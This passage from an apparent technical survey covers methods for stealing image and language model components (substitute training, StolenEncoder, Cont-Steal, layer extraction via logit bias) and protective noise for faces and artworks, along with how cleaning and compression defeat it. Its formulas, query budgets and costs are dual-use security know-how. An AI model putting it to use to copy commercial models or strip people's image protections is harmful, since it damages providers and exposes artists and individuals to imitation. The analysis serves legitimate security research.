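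An attacker may not need the parent encoder. Jia and colleagues' five stand-ins included no encoder from the Qwen family, and the developers of Qwen2.5-VL had trained its encoder further together with the language model. IAU-FOA still succeeded in 82.1 per cent of cases on the 7-billion-parameter version. AudioCLIP resisted a 2023 attack that used one or two stand-ins, but nobody appears to have tried the newer methods on it.

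Outsiders can only guess which model a closed product's encoder was derived from. Zhang and colleagues suggested that Titan might be partly based on CLIP because their pictures gave the search a better starting point, but they also acknowledged that the method might simply work on unrelated encoders. The results on Qwen2.5-VL make the second explanation more likely than it seemed in 2023, so successful transfer is poor evidence of where a hidden encoder came from.

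The provider is in a better position because it has both networks. It can make altered pictures on the parent and on an ensemble of other public encoders, feed them to the private encoder, and measure how close they come to their targets. Repeating this at several checkpoints would show whether further training reduces the exposure. None of the studies here reports such a test for an encoder behind an image-prompt adapter.

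## Training a copy of a hidden component

A public stand-in is useful only as far as it resembles the hidden encoder. If a service answers queries, an attacker can also train a network to reproduce its answers, then run projected gradient descent on that copy. The studies discussed here, published between 2016 and 2024, mostly attacked models smaller than the encoders in current products, so their reported costs and success rates are mainly of historical interest.

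### Training on a classifier's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, demonstrated the method on commercial classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Their attacker saw only the label that the target chose for each picture. The attacker starts with a small set of suitable pictures, such as 100 handwritten digits, asks the target to label them, and trains a first copy on the labels. Each picture x then yields a new one,

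x_new = x + λ · sign(∇s_y(x))

where s_y is the copy's score for the label y that the target gave, and λ is 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. This moves the picture in a direction in which the copy's answer changes quickly, so the target's label for the new picture is likely to be informative. The attacker gets that label, retrains the copy on the larger set and repeats. The set doubles in each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the copies failed to learn.

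One target was a digit classifier on MetaMind's online service that was 95 per cent accurate. A copy that started from 150 standard test digits reached 81 per cent accuracy, and one that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad reached 67 per cent. Altered digits made on the first copy misled the target 84 per cent of the time, and those made on the second did so 79 per cent of the time. Attacks of this kind also misled classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services 96 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively, after only 800 queries. These attacks had an easy task, however, because the perturbation budget was 0.3 of the full range, nearly ten times 8/255, and any wrong label counted as a success.

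A copy's accuracy seems to be a fair guide to how well attacks transfer from it when the target is a simple classifier. The evidence is a small comparison by Papernot and colleagues of nine copies of a digit classifier. The correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.88 across the nine, and about 0.81 without the copy that shared the target's architecture. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there is no strong correlation, based on a test on traffic signs in which the least accurate of three copies did at least as well as the others.

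### Copying an encoder from its embeddings

Some companies sell access to an encoder and return the embedding itself. From here on, f is the hidden encoder and s is the copy. The simplest approach is to query f with a set of pictures xᵢ and train s to minimise the average distance between f(xᵢ) and s(xᵢ). With few pictures, this gives a poor copy. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, added a second term:

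loss = average of [ d(f(xᵢ), s(xᵢ)) + λ · d(f(xᵢ), s(A(xᵢ))) ]

Here d is Euclidean distance, λ is 20, and A randomly flips, recolours or greys the picture. The second term uses f's embedding of the original picture as the target for the altered version too. Many encoders are trained to give both versions nearly the same embedding, so the attacker needs only one query per picture.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained traffic-sign classifiers on the embeddings from different copies, each made with 2,500 pictures. Accuracy was 51.5 per cent with the first term alone and 79.2 per cent with both. Also querying f for every altered version of the pictures took 252,500 queries and gave 79.1 per cent, so skipping those extra queries did not reduce accuracy.

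They also copied a version of CLIP built on the ResNet-50 architecture, using 113,000 pictures and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI had spent about 256,000 processor-hours on the original. In four tasks, such as recognising digits and clothing, classifiers built on the copy kept at least 93 per cent of the accuracy of those built on CLIP. For a commercial encoder from Clarifai, a copy made with 5,000 queries costing $16 kept at least 95 per cent of the accuracy.

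Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, argued that matching each embedding separately wastes information, because the other pictures' embeddings help to show where each one belongs. Their method, Cont-Steal, uses a contrastive loss much like the one that trained CLIP. For picture i in a batch,

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(sᵢ, fᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(cos(sᵢ, fₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cos(sᵢ, sₖ)/τ) ) ]

where sᵢ and fᵢ are the copy's and the target's embeddings of two random alterations of the picture, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as sᵢ moves towards fᵢ and away from the embeddings of other pictures. Sha and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test pictures that get the same label from classifiers built on the copy and on the original. For CLIP's image encoder, with training pictures from a general photo collection, agreement rose from 0.55 with simple matching to 0.91 with Cont-Steal.

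The Cont-Steal paper estimates that copying one small encoder costs $11.83, compared with $58.68 for training it from scratch. The estimate includes $10 for queries at $1 per thousand, enough to query each of 10,000 pictures once. But Cont-Steal sends the target a newly altered version of every picture in every round of training. With 2,500 pictures and 100 rounds, that is 250,000 queries, or $250 at the same price. Copying an encoder this small could therefore cost more than training it.

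Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, reduced the number of queries by replacing the changing answers with a fixed one. They query the target with n altered versions of each picture, usually ten, and average the embeddings into a prototype:

pᵢ = (1/n) Σ f(A_c(xᵢ)), for c = 1 to n

The average is more reliable than any single embedding, because some alterations move a picture's embedding close to those of other pictures. Training then needs no further queries. The loss has a contrastive part, similar to Cont-Steal's, and a part that aligns the copy's embedding with the prototype in both length and direction:

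alignment loss = average of [ log ‖s(A(xᵢ)) − pᵢ‖² − log c ]

where c is their cosine similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm makes an error matter more when the match is already close. A rise in squared error from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 to the loss, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. For CLIP, Wu and colleagues gave the alignment part 20 times the weight of the contrastive part. CLIP's picture embeddings are unevenly spread because they share their space with text, and too much contrastive training would spread the copy's embeddings evenly.

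They compared the methods on one small encoder, using the same 2,500 pictures. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on each copy as a percentage of the accuracy of those built on the original, averaged over seven tasks.

| Method | Queries | Share of the original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 2,500 | 64.0 |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 82.1 |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 88.5 |
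| Prototypes, one version per picture | 2,500 | 89.8 |
| Prototypes, ten versions per picture | 25,000 | 93.7 |

Larger encoders need more queries. Wu and colleagues copied CLIP with 60,000 pictures, or 600,000 queries at ten versions per picture. At the $3.20 per thousand that Clarifai charged, those queries would cost about $1,920, compared with about $360 for Liu and colleagues' 113,000 queries.

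The best distance to minimise differed between studies. Liu and colleagues got much better copies with Euclidean distance than with cosine similarity, at 74.6 against 59.1 per cent on traffic signs for one encoder. Wu and colleagues got better results with cosine similarity, which averaged 72.5 per cent over seven tasks, against 61.0 per cent for mean squared error. The two groups used different losses, architectures and classifiers, so the cause is hard to isolate. An attacker interested in adapters has some reason to prefer cosine similarity, because Chen and colleagues found that direction matters more than length for grid features.

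### What a copy can learn from each kind of output

Most image services do not return embeddings. The table compares what different outputs offer an attacker who wants to train a copy.

| Output | Size of one answer | What a copy can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse | At most 1 bit | The side of one boundary on which the picture falls |
| Label from ten classes | At most 3.3 bits | The best class, but not by how much |
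| Scores for ten classes | Nine independent numbers | How well the picture fits each class |
| Embedding | 1,024 numbers for the CLIP version that Liu and colleagues copied | The encoder's complete output for that picture |
| Generated picture | About 3.1 million values at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | The embedding's effect, mixed with the effects of the text prompt, the starting noise and the generator |

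Sha and colleagues compared labels, scores and embeddings directly. Their target was an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a ten-class classifier on top. When the attacker's queries were also CIFAR-10 pictures, training the copy simply to match the target's embeddings gave an agreement of 0.785, and training it on labels gave 0.712. When the queries were photographs of house numbers, embeddings still gave 0.507, but labels gave only 0.192, not far above the 0.1 expected from guessing. None of the ten labels fits a house number, but the embedding still contains information about its shapes and colours. Training on scores was also less effective than training on embeddings. With pictures from another general collection, the copy's accuracy was 0.359 using scores and 0.500 using embeddings.

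None of these studies trained a copy on generated pictures. Such pictures contain a lot of information about the embedding, since IP-Adapter decodes CLIP features well. An attacker could run them through a public encoder and use the results as rough estimates of the hidden encoder's output. However, these estimates would be in the public encoder's embedding space, and the attacker would need several generations per input picture to average out the starting noise. Copying a generator's encoder this way is plausible, but the success of StolenEncoder and its successors is not evidence that it works.

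Accept-or-refuse answers are even less promising for training a copy of the encoder. The decision may come from a separate filter, in which case training on it would not push the copy to reproduce the encoder's embeddings.

### Recovering one layer exactly

Trained copies are approximations. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, instead calculated the weights of one layer of commercial language models almost exactly. In its last layer, a language model turns an internal vector g(p), computed from the prompt p, into one score for each token, the pieces of text from which it builds its output:

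z = W · g(p)

The vector has h entries, and the matrix W has one row per token and h columns. Every list of scores is a mixture of those same h columns, and h is much smaller than the vocabulary. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, any list of 50,000 scores could be computed from two other independent lists. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting the lists of scores for many random prompts and counting how many are linearly independent.

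The same answers reveal W, up to one ambiguity. Put the lists of scores side by side in a matrix Q, and the internal vectors in a matrix H. Then, for any invertible h × h matrix M,

Q = W · H = (W · M) · (M⁻¹ · H)

Factorising Q gives W · M for some unknown M. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for models of this type, no attacker can recover W itself from the scores alone.

The companies' interfaces did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities, but also let users add a bias B to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could use this to push any token i into the top five alongside a reference token R, and calculate

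z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

where y stands for the returned logarithms. With B = 10, y_R = −3 and y_i = −1, the token's true score is 8 below the reference. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives the full list, apart from a constant that does not affect the probabilities.

For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths, h, were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. OpenAI confirmed the results. For a GPT-3.5 model, the researchers measured only the width and estimated that recovering the layer would cost about $2,000 in queries. They could also reconstruct the scores without seeing any probabilities, using about 3.7 queries per score, by changing the biases and observing which token ranked first. An interface that returns only the top token can therefore still reveal precise scores if users control enough of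 the input. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past one layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. One layer by itself is of little use for an attack on pictures, because the gradient also depends on all the other layers.

Exact recovery would matter more if the hidden layer were the only private part of the model. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on models with a public encoder and a private final layer, which an attacker can extract with a similar calculation. A generator with a public image encoder and a private projection network like IP-Adapter's looks similar. But the calculation requires the private layer's outputs, and an image service returns only the finished picture.

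### When a copy is close enough

Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers who steal models have two goals, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some task, while a high-fidelity copy gives nearly the same output as the original for every input. An attacker who wants to run a rival service needs accuracy, but one who wants to make adversarial images needs fidelity, at least for those images.

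Let x now be the altered picture and t the target picture. The attacker brings s(x) close to s(t) and hopes that f(x) ends up close to f(t). If both encoders place their embeddings in the same space and d is Euclidean distance, the direct route from f(x) to f(t) cannot be longer than a detour through s(x) and s(t):

d(f(x), f(t)) ≤ d(f(x), s(x)) + d(s(x), s(t)) + d(s(t), f(t))

The first term is the copy's error on the altered picture. The middle term is the distance that the attacker can compute and minimises. The last term is the copy's error on the target, an ordinary picture.

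Suppose the attack reaches a distance of 0.10 on the copy, and the copy's error on the target is 0.05. If its error on the altered picture is also 0.05, the distance in the hidden encoder is at most

0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20

If the error on the altered picture is 0.60, the limit is

0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75

An upper limit of 0.75 does not prove that the attack failed, but rearranging the same inequality gives a lower limit of 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the altered picture must be at least that far from its target. For embeddings of length one, a distance of 0.20 means a cosine similarity of 0.98, while distances of 0.45 and 0.75 mean 0.90 and 0.72. Whether the second picture still misleads a generator depends on the adapter. Chen and colleagues' attack on one global adapter worked at an average similarity of 0.898, near the top of the range from 0.72 to 0.90.

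A test on ordinary pictures cannot distinguish the two cases. If a copy has an average error of 0.05 on 10,000 ordinary pictures, adding one altered picture with an error of 0.60 raises the average to only about 0.05005. Altered pictures are also more likely to have large errors, because the attacker searches for small changes that have a large effect on the copy, and this search tends to find any flaw in the copy that makes such changes look effective.

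An attacker who can see embeddings can check whether an altered picture works against f by submitting it once and measuring how far its embedding is from the target embedding. A picture that fails can be added to the training set for a better copy. Papernot and colleagues' method does something similar from the start, since it queries the model being copied at points where the copy is sensitive. The three encoder-copying methods train on flipped, cropped and colour-adjusted images, which are closer to ordinary photographs than to adversarial images.

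### The same task with different internal features

The inequality assumes that f and s use the same coordinates. Two networks can do the same job equally well with different coordinates, as Tu, Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021). They studied groups of drones or self-driving cars that detect objects together. Each machine's network converts its sensor data into intermediate features and sends these to the other machines, which combine them with their own. The attacker alters the features in one message, within a small limit, so that the receiver misses objects or detects ones that aren't there.

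To attack a hidden network, Tu and colleagues trained a surrogate with the same architecture, data and training schedule. In the drone test, messages altered using the surrogate lowered the hidden network's detection score only from 66.28 to 66.21 out of 100. Both networks could detect objects, but their training didn't require them to represent a given object with the same features. For example, one network could use its first channel for edges and its second for corners, while the other did the reverse.

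They then assumed that the attacker could intercept real messages. They trained a second network to distinguish the surrogate's features from the intercepted ones, while training the surrogate to make the two indistinguishable. With this alignment, the attack reduced the score to 42.59. In the car test, the attack reduced the score from 82.19 to 72.45, compared with 7.55 for an attacker with the real weights.

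These attacks altered features directly. Altering a picture is less demanding because the copy does not need to share the original's coordinates. A picture altered on a rotated copy still reaches its target in the original, as it does with a private encoder whose training rotated all embeddings together. The error bound also holds once the copy's embeddings are rotated back. Shared coordinates matter when the attacker feeds features or embeddings straight into a hidden component. A copy trained on embeddings learns the original's coordinates from its training data, but one trained only on labels usually does not.

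### Which studies attacked the original

A copy can be good at a task without being useful for attacks on the original, so studies that tested such attacks provide better evidence of the danger.

| Study | What the attacker saw | Attack on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Labels | Yes, on classifiers |
| Liu and colleagues | Embeddings | No, only task accuracy |
| Sha and colleagues | Labels, scores or embeddings | Yes, in one experiment |
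| Wu and colleagues | Embeddings | No, only task accuracy |
| Tu and colleagues | Intercepted features | Yes, but on features instead of pictures |
| Carlini and colleagues | Probabilities or chosen tokens | No, left to future work |

Only Sha and colleagues used a copied image encoder to attack the original. They altered pictures by running projected gradient descent on the copy, which reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the original to 20.3 per cent. Such a classifier reached about 73 per cent in a similar test without an attack. But pictures made on an unrelated network, trained only to read house numbers, reduced accuracy to 24.6 per cent, so copying the encoder improved the attack by only about four percentage points. The attack only had to cause wrong labels, which may be easy with almost any surrogate. A copy could therefore have a larger advantage when the attacker wants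 a particular embedding, but none of these studies tested that.

Task accuracy is a poor test of whether a copied encoder gives the same outputs as the original. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on traffic signs, the original reached 80.7 per cent and the copy 79.2 per cent, but an encoder trained on the attacker's own 2,500 pictures, without querying the target, reached 71.4 per cent. Most of the copy's accuracy could therefore be achieved without copying anything. On house numbers, their copies beat the originals, in one case by 73.5 to 57.0 per cent. A copy that does so much better than its original is useful as an encoder, but it must be giving different outputs for many pictures.

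### What the attacker gains and what it costs

Attackers train a copy mainly to obtain useful gradients. A provider can hide its own network's gradients, or train the network so that they point in unhelpful directions, but the attacker can compute gradients on the copy instead. In one of Papernot and colleagues' tests, the target had been adversarially trained on small perturbations. A one-step attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time using the target's own gradients and 39 per cent using the copy's. When the target was trained on larger perturbations, the copy-based attack succeeded only 1.3 per cent of the time, so copying got around misleading gradients but did not overcome actual robustness.

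A copy also allows unlimited attempts offline. The alternative is to estimate the gradient by querying the target directly, which *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* did successfully against classifiers on Clarifai's service. In the most basic version, the attacker changes one pixel value at a time and measures how the scores change. At two queries per value, one gradient for a 224 × 224 colour picture takes about 301,000 queries. Better methods need far fewer but still query the target for each new picture, whereas a copy needs queries mainly during training. If a direct search took 2,000 queries per picture and a copy took 25,000 in total, the copy would need fewer queries overall from the thirteenth picture onwards.

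Training a copy changes what the provider can observe. The training queries may look like ordinary pictures from a paying customer, and Papernot and colleagues note that attackers can spread them over several accounts. The attacker then makes the hundreds of attempts needed for each adversarial image on their own computer. In the three-party attack, the provider may see nothing more until an unsuspecting user uploads the image. Measures against copying therefore have to work during the training queries, and a later section on withholding components covers these measures.

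But the attacker has to pay for the queries and may still end up with a poor copy. Public stand-ins cost nothing to query, and the ensembles of 2026 mislead closed vision-language models in most attempts, so a copy is worth training only if it does better than they do. None of the copying studies compared a copy with such an ensemble. Sha and colleagues used a house-number network as their baseline, which was much weaker than several CLIP encoders would be. An attacker could also start from a public encoder and train it further on the hidden encoder's outputs, which should take fewer queries if the two are related.

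The risk is probably greatest for a company that uses the same private encoder in an image generator and a paid embedding service. Customers of the embedding service could train a copy on the encoder's exact outputs and check each altered picture with one more query. They could then publish the pictures that work, for users of the generator to find.

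## Protective noise and passwords for personal images

Owners of portraits and paintings can use the same attack on a public encoder to make protective noise, meant to prevent others from imitating the face or style. The owner's task is easier than that of Chen and colleagues' attacker because the imitation can fail in any way, but harder because the imitator chooses the generator after the owner has published the picture.

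### Why the imitator moves second

The owner chooses the noise δ once, before publishing the picture x. The imitator can then choose a generator G and a way c of processing the picture, such as compression or denoising. The owner's problem is therefore

minimise over δ: [ maximum over G and c of S(x, G(c(x + δ))) ]

where S is the similarity between the owner's face or style and the one in the output, and δ stays within the perturbation budget. The maximum is there because the imitator can try many combinations and keep the best result. If the noise had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of ten combinations, and the outcomes were independent, it would defeat all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Many generators share an encoder, so real outcomes tend to go together and the owner does somewhat better than that. But an adapter needs only one picture, so a single unprotected portrait on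 an old website may be all the imitator needs.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, examined how a company can respond to two earlier tools, Fawkes and LowKey, after people have posted portraits altered with them. Both tools alter portraits so that a face-recognition system trained on them will fail to recognise the same person in ordinary photographs. A company that collects such portraits can run the public tool on other people's faces and train an encoder to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. It can also wait for a better encoder. Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a face encoder from March 2021. LowKey failed against an encoder that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned from CLIP, which OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. A better tool can't protect pictures the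 company already has, and those stay useful for years because a face changes slowly.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, three tools that add noise to a picture meant to stop a generator from learning from it. The forger in their tests fine-tunes (further trains) Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by one artist. Annotators compared the results with pictures from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work. If the protection had no effect, they would prefer the forger's version half the time.

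With Glaze, they preferred it 30 per cent of the time, whereas the Glaze team's own evaluation implied at most 10 per cent. The forger had not tried to remove the noise and had only used a different fine-tuning script from the team's. When the forger added random noise and then upscaled the pictures, the figure for the median artist reached 40 per cent or more with all three tools. The Glaze team released version 2.1 in response, but it does not protect pictures that artists had already published with earlier versions.

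Cleaning has since become easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models and simply told them to remove the noise. In one test, they fine-tuned a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. A CLIP classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 1.3 per cent of the imitations without cleaning, 48.2 per cent after a specialised removal method and 74.6 per cent after cleaning with FLUX. More capable models generally cleaned better, so protection that works today may weaken as generators improve.

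Pleimling and colleagues also built the cleaning model into the process that creates the noise for UnGANable, an older defence against face manipulation. In a test with 17 pictures, only 17 per cent then resisted cleaning. Of the six schemes in the study, only Mist and UnGANable aim to prevent imitation, while the other four are watermarks or tracing marks. None of the tests used an image-prompt adapter.

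Other attempts to make noise survive cleaning have had modest results. They mostly concern DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a generator one person's face from a few photographs. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that DreamBooth could reconstruct a protected face after either simple filtering or cleaning with a diffusion model. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) introduces AntiPure, which targets the cleaning step. In one comparison, the generated faces' similarity to the real person was 0.55 with AntiPure and 0.59 with an older kind of noise.

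### IDProtector: one network that predicts the noise

Those tools mainly target fine-tuning. Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed *IDProtector* to defend against adapters and similar methods, which need only one photograph and no training. Projected gradient descent on their objective took 4,089 seconds per photograph, so they trained a network to predict the noise directly. Training took ten days on four high-end graphics processors, with 190,000 photographs of celebrities. The finished network protects a photograph in 0.17 seconds.

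The network, a vision transformer, receives a copy of the photograph at 224 × 224 pixels and a mask that marks the face. It outputs a change for every pixel value, and the software enlarges this noise to the size of the original photograph and adds it. In training, the network minimised

L = Σᵢ αᵢ · cos(eᵢ, e′ᵢ) + penalties for large changes

where eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the embeddings of the original and the protected photograph in imitation method i, and αᵢ is that method's weight. The sum covers four methods. IP-Adapter, IP-Adapter Plus and PhotoMaker read the face through versions of CLIP, while InstantID uses ArcFace. The loss names no target, so the embedding may move in any direction that takes it away from the original.

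InstantID rotates and scales each face to a standard position before encoding it, and small errors in this step could weaken the noise. Song and colleagues therefore added small random errors to this alignment during training. In their experiments with the other three methods, this also helped the noise withstand cropping and compression.

The table shows the ArcFace cosine similarity between the original and generated faces at a budget of 9/255. The last column gives the result of the slow method, which optimises the noise for each photograph separately.

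| Imitation method | Unprotected | IDProtector | Noise optimised per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.176 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| IP-Adapter Plus | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.072 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.265 | 0.123 | 0.094 |
| InstantID | 0.775 | 0.231 | −0.166 |

InstantID provides the most useful test because it is the only one of the four that reproduced the unprotected faces well. The other three produced little resemblance to remove. The last column also shows that the faster method, a network that must handle every face, does worse than noise computed for a single face.

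IDProtector also worked on methods it was not trained on. On IP-Adapter-FaceID, similarity fell from 0.565 to 0.153, though that adapter uses the same kind of face network as InstantID. Song and colleagues also tested two closed services. On Jing Gou, similarity fell from 0.672 to 0.131, which is good evidence of transfer to a closed system. The drop on Midjourney, from 0.199 to 0.098, is much weaker evidence because the service hardly preserved the faces even without protection.

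Saving the protected photographs as JPEGs at quality 85 raised InstantID's score only from 0.231 to 0.241, and cropping up to a fifth of the picture did not weaken the protection. Song and colleagues did not try to clean the photographs with a generative model, and they acknowledge that the noise is not fully invisible.

### IDGuardian: disturbing the denoising as well

Noise that misleads an image encoder has little effect on an imitator who fine-tunes a generator with DreamBooth, which learns the face from the photographs without using such an encoder. In *No Way To Steal My Face*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to cover both cases with IDGuardian, a method that disrupts how a model extracts the identity from the photograph and how it injects that identity into the generated picture.

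The first part resembles IDProtector's loss, with CLIP and the face encoder FaceNet. For the second, Xiong and colleagues run the denoising network of one surrogate, a face version of IP-Adapter Plus for SDXL. If y is the identity embedding of the original photograph and y′ that of the protected one, the quantity of interest is

ε(xₜ, t, y′) − ε(xₜ, t, y)

where ε is the network's noise prediction for the noisy picture xₜ at step t. The difference shows how the protected photograph changes the direction of a denoising step. IDGuardian uses it to steer generation away from the real face.

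An exact method would trace this difference back through the network to the pixels. As a shortcut, Xiong and colleagues enlarge the difference to the size of the photograph, keep its first three channels and combine it with the gradient from the encoders. There is no mathematical guarantee that this points in a helpful direction, but it greatly improved protection in their tests. Adding this step lowered similarity from 0.175 to 0.036 on IP-Adapter and from 0.497 to 0.336 on DreamBooth. Similarity on DreamBooth was 0.525 without any protection, so the encoder gradient alone gave almost no protection there.

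IDGuardian optimises each photograph separately, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The 200 optimisation steps take 47 seconds per photograph. The next table gives the average similarity according to three face-recognition networks, on photographs of 50 people.

| Imitation method | Unprotected | IDProtector | IDGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.291 | 0.036 |
| IP-Adapter Plus, SDXL (the surrogate) | 0.582 | 0.425 | 0.126 |
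| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.336 | 0.263 | 0.220 |
| InfiniteID | 0.675 | 0.603 | 0.444 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.240 | 0.142 |
| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.402 | 0.336 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.541 | 0.301 |

Protection was strongest on the surrogate and the closely related IP-Adapter. It carried over unevenly to the other methods. InfiniteID still reached a similarity of 0.444 with a protected photograph, higher than IP-Adapter achieved with an unprotected one. On DreamBooth, the older protection method AdvDM did equally well, with a similarity of 0.337.

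IDProtector did much worse here than in its developers' tests. On IP-Adapter, it reduced the similarity by about a quarter, compared with two-thirds in the earlier study. Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. In the new test, IDProtector reduced the similarity by 39 per cent when measured with ArcFace alone, but by only 13 per cent when measured with FaceNet. A low score from one face-recognition network is therefore weak evidence that a face has become unrecognisable. Xiong and colleagues also asked people which method's output looked least like the original person, and 92 per cent of the responses favoured IDGuardian. This result ranks the methods but does not show how often a viewer would still recognise the person.

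JPEG compression considerably weakened IDGuardian on the surrogate, where it had worked best. Similarity there rose from 0.126 to 0.340 at quality 85 and to about 0.40 at quality 70. Impress, a method for removing protective noise, raised it from 0.126 to 0.329. InfiniteYou's score barely changed with either compression or Impress. Impress is older than IDGuardian, so its designers could not have tailored it to that defence, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as an adaptive threat. An adaptive imitator could use IDGuardian's published code to make pairs of protected and unprotected faces and train an encoder on them, as in the attack on Fawkes.

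Evidence on closed services is limited. Xiong and colleagues tested Seedream 4.0, Qwen-Image, Kling-AI and Ihuiwa, but they show only example pictures and describe the result as "a certain degree of defense".

The same group soon found limits to its own method. In *RotGuard*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that generators can still reproduce faces protected with IDProtector or IDGuardian, particularly when the imitator's model differs from the surrogate. They looked for the cause in the cross-attention queries, the vectors with which each location in the latent looks up information from the prompt. Changing the queries' lengths, or rotating them all together, left the generated person recognisable. Rotating each query independently did not. Earlier kinds of noise had hardly changed the angles between queries, so RotGuard adds a term that does:

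‖Q̂′Q̂′ᵀ − Q̂Q̂ᵀ‖²

Here the rows of Q̂ and Q̂′ are the queries for the original and the protected photograph, scaled to length one, so each product contains the cosines of the angles between them. The owner maximises the difference between the products. Xiong and colleagues report that this method transfers better across architectures. However, the owner still has to protect the photograph before an imitator acts, and the next imitator can choose a model or a cleaning method that RotGuard's developers never saw.

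### Adapter Shield: encrypting the embedding

Ordinary protective noise also blocks people the owner wants to allow. For example, an illustrator may want a publisher, but no one else, to be able to generate pictures in her style. *Adapter Shield* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a password.

The owner first runs the picture x through the public image encoder f to get the embedding e = f(x). A small network, the encryptor, then combines e with a password k, which is a list of as many numbers as the embedding has:

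e* = Enc(e, k)

A second network, the decryptor, reverses this for anyone with the right password, so that Dec(e*, k) ≈ e. The two networks train together with a loss that pushes the encrypted embedding away from the original, pulls the decrypted one towards it when the password is right, and pushes it away when the password is wrong. Further terms keep the results apart for different passwords, and for different pictures under the same password.

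In the second stage, the owner changes the picture itself, producing x′ by running the usual attack on the public encoder with the encrypted embedding e* as the target. The attack runs against two encoders at once and applies blur and random noise during the search so that x′ can withstand them. It stops when the similarity to e* passes 0.75 for faces or 0.65 for artworks. The perturbation budget is 11/255 for faces and 21/255 for artworks, and the artwork budget is large enough for the changes to show in smooth areas of a painting.

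An imitator who gives x′ to an adapter gets a picture that resembles neither the face nor the style, because it is based on the encrypted embedding. A licensed user computes f(x′), runs it through the decryptor with the password, and passes the result to the adapter. This requires software that lets the user insert the decryptor between the encoder and the rest of the generator. On a closed service that accepts only pictures, the provider would have to install the decryptor.

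### Adapter Shield's results and the effect of compression

Noise made for both encoders at once reduced the similarity between the original and protected embeddings to 0.14 for IP-Adapter-FaceID and 0.07 for InstantID. For artworks, the similarity was 0.12 for IP-Adapter and 0.27 for IP-Adapter Plus. Noise from four tools for preventing fine-tuning left similarities above 0.7, as expected, since those tools do not target these encoders.

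These numbers can't be compared with IDProtector's. Jia and colleagues describe the face scores as similarities between generated and original faces, but unprotected photographs score exactly 1.0, which no real generator achieves. The same values appear in their robustness test as similarities between embeddings. The scores therefore seem to measure how far the embedding moved, and the evidence that imitation fails comes mainly from the example pictures.

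The decryptor recovered embeddings whose similarity to the originals was 0.92 to 0.99. That test appears to start from the encrypted embedding, but a licensed user has only the picture, and the similarity between its embedding and the encrypted one may be no higher than 0.65 or 0.75. The example pictures suggest that decrypting from the picture still works well enough, but Jia and colleagues give no score for it.

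The robustness test used noise made for a single encoder and measured how close the protected picture's embedding was to the original's after processing. Higher values are better for the imitator.

| Adapter | No processing | Random noise | Blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-FaceID | 0.051 | 0.168 | 0.141 | 0.368 |
| InstantID | −0.011 | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.388 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.011 | 0.185 | 0.055 | 0.687 |
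| IP-Adapter Plus | 0.252 | 0.386 | 0.289 | 0.668 |

Compression raised the similarity for IP-Adapter from about 0.01 to 0.69. The quality setting was 0.9, presumably 90 on the usual scale of 100, which is milder than many websites use. The adapter determines whether 0.69 is enough for a convincing imitation. In Chen and colleagues' attack, a grid adapter followed its target closely at an average similarity of 0.636. IP-Adapter Plus is also a grid adapter, so a protected painting at 0.668 may have lost most of its protection. The website hosting the picture may compress it, so an imitator may not have to. Compression also moves the embedding away from the encrypted one, which could make decryption fail for a licensed user.

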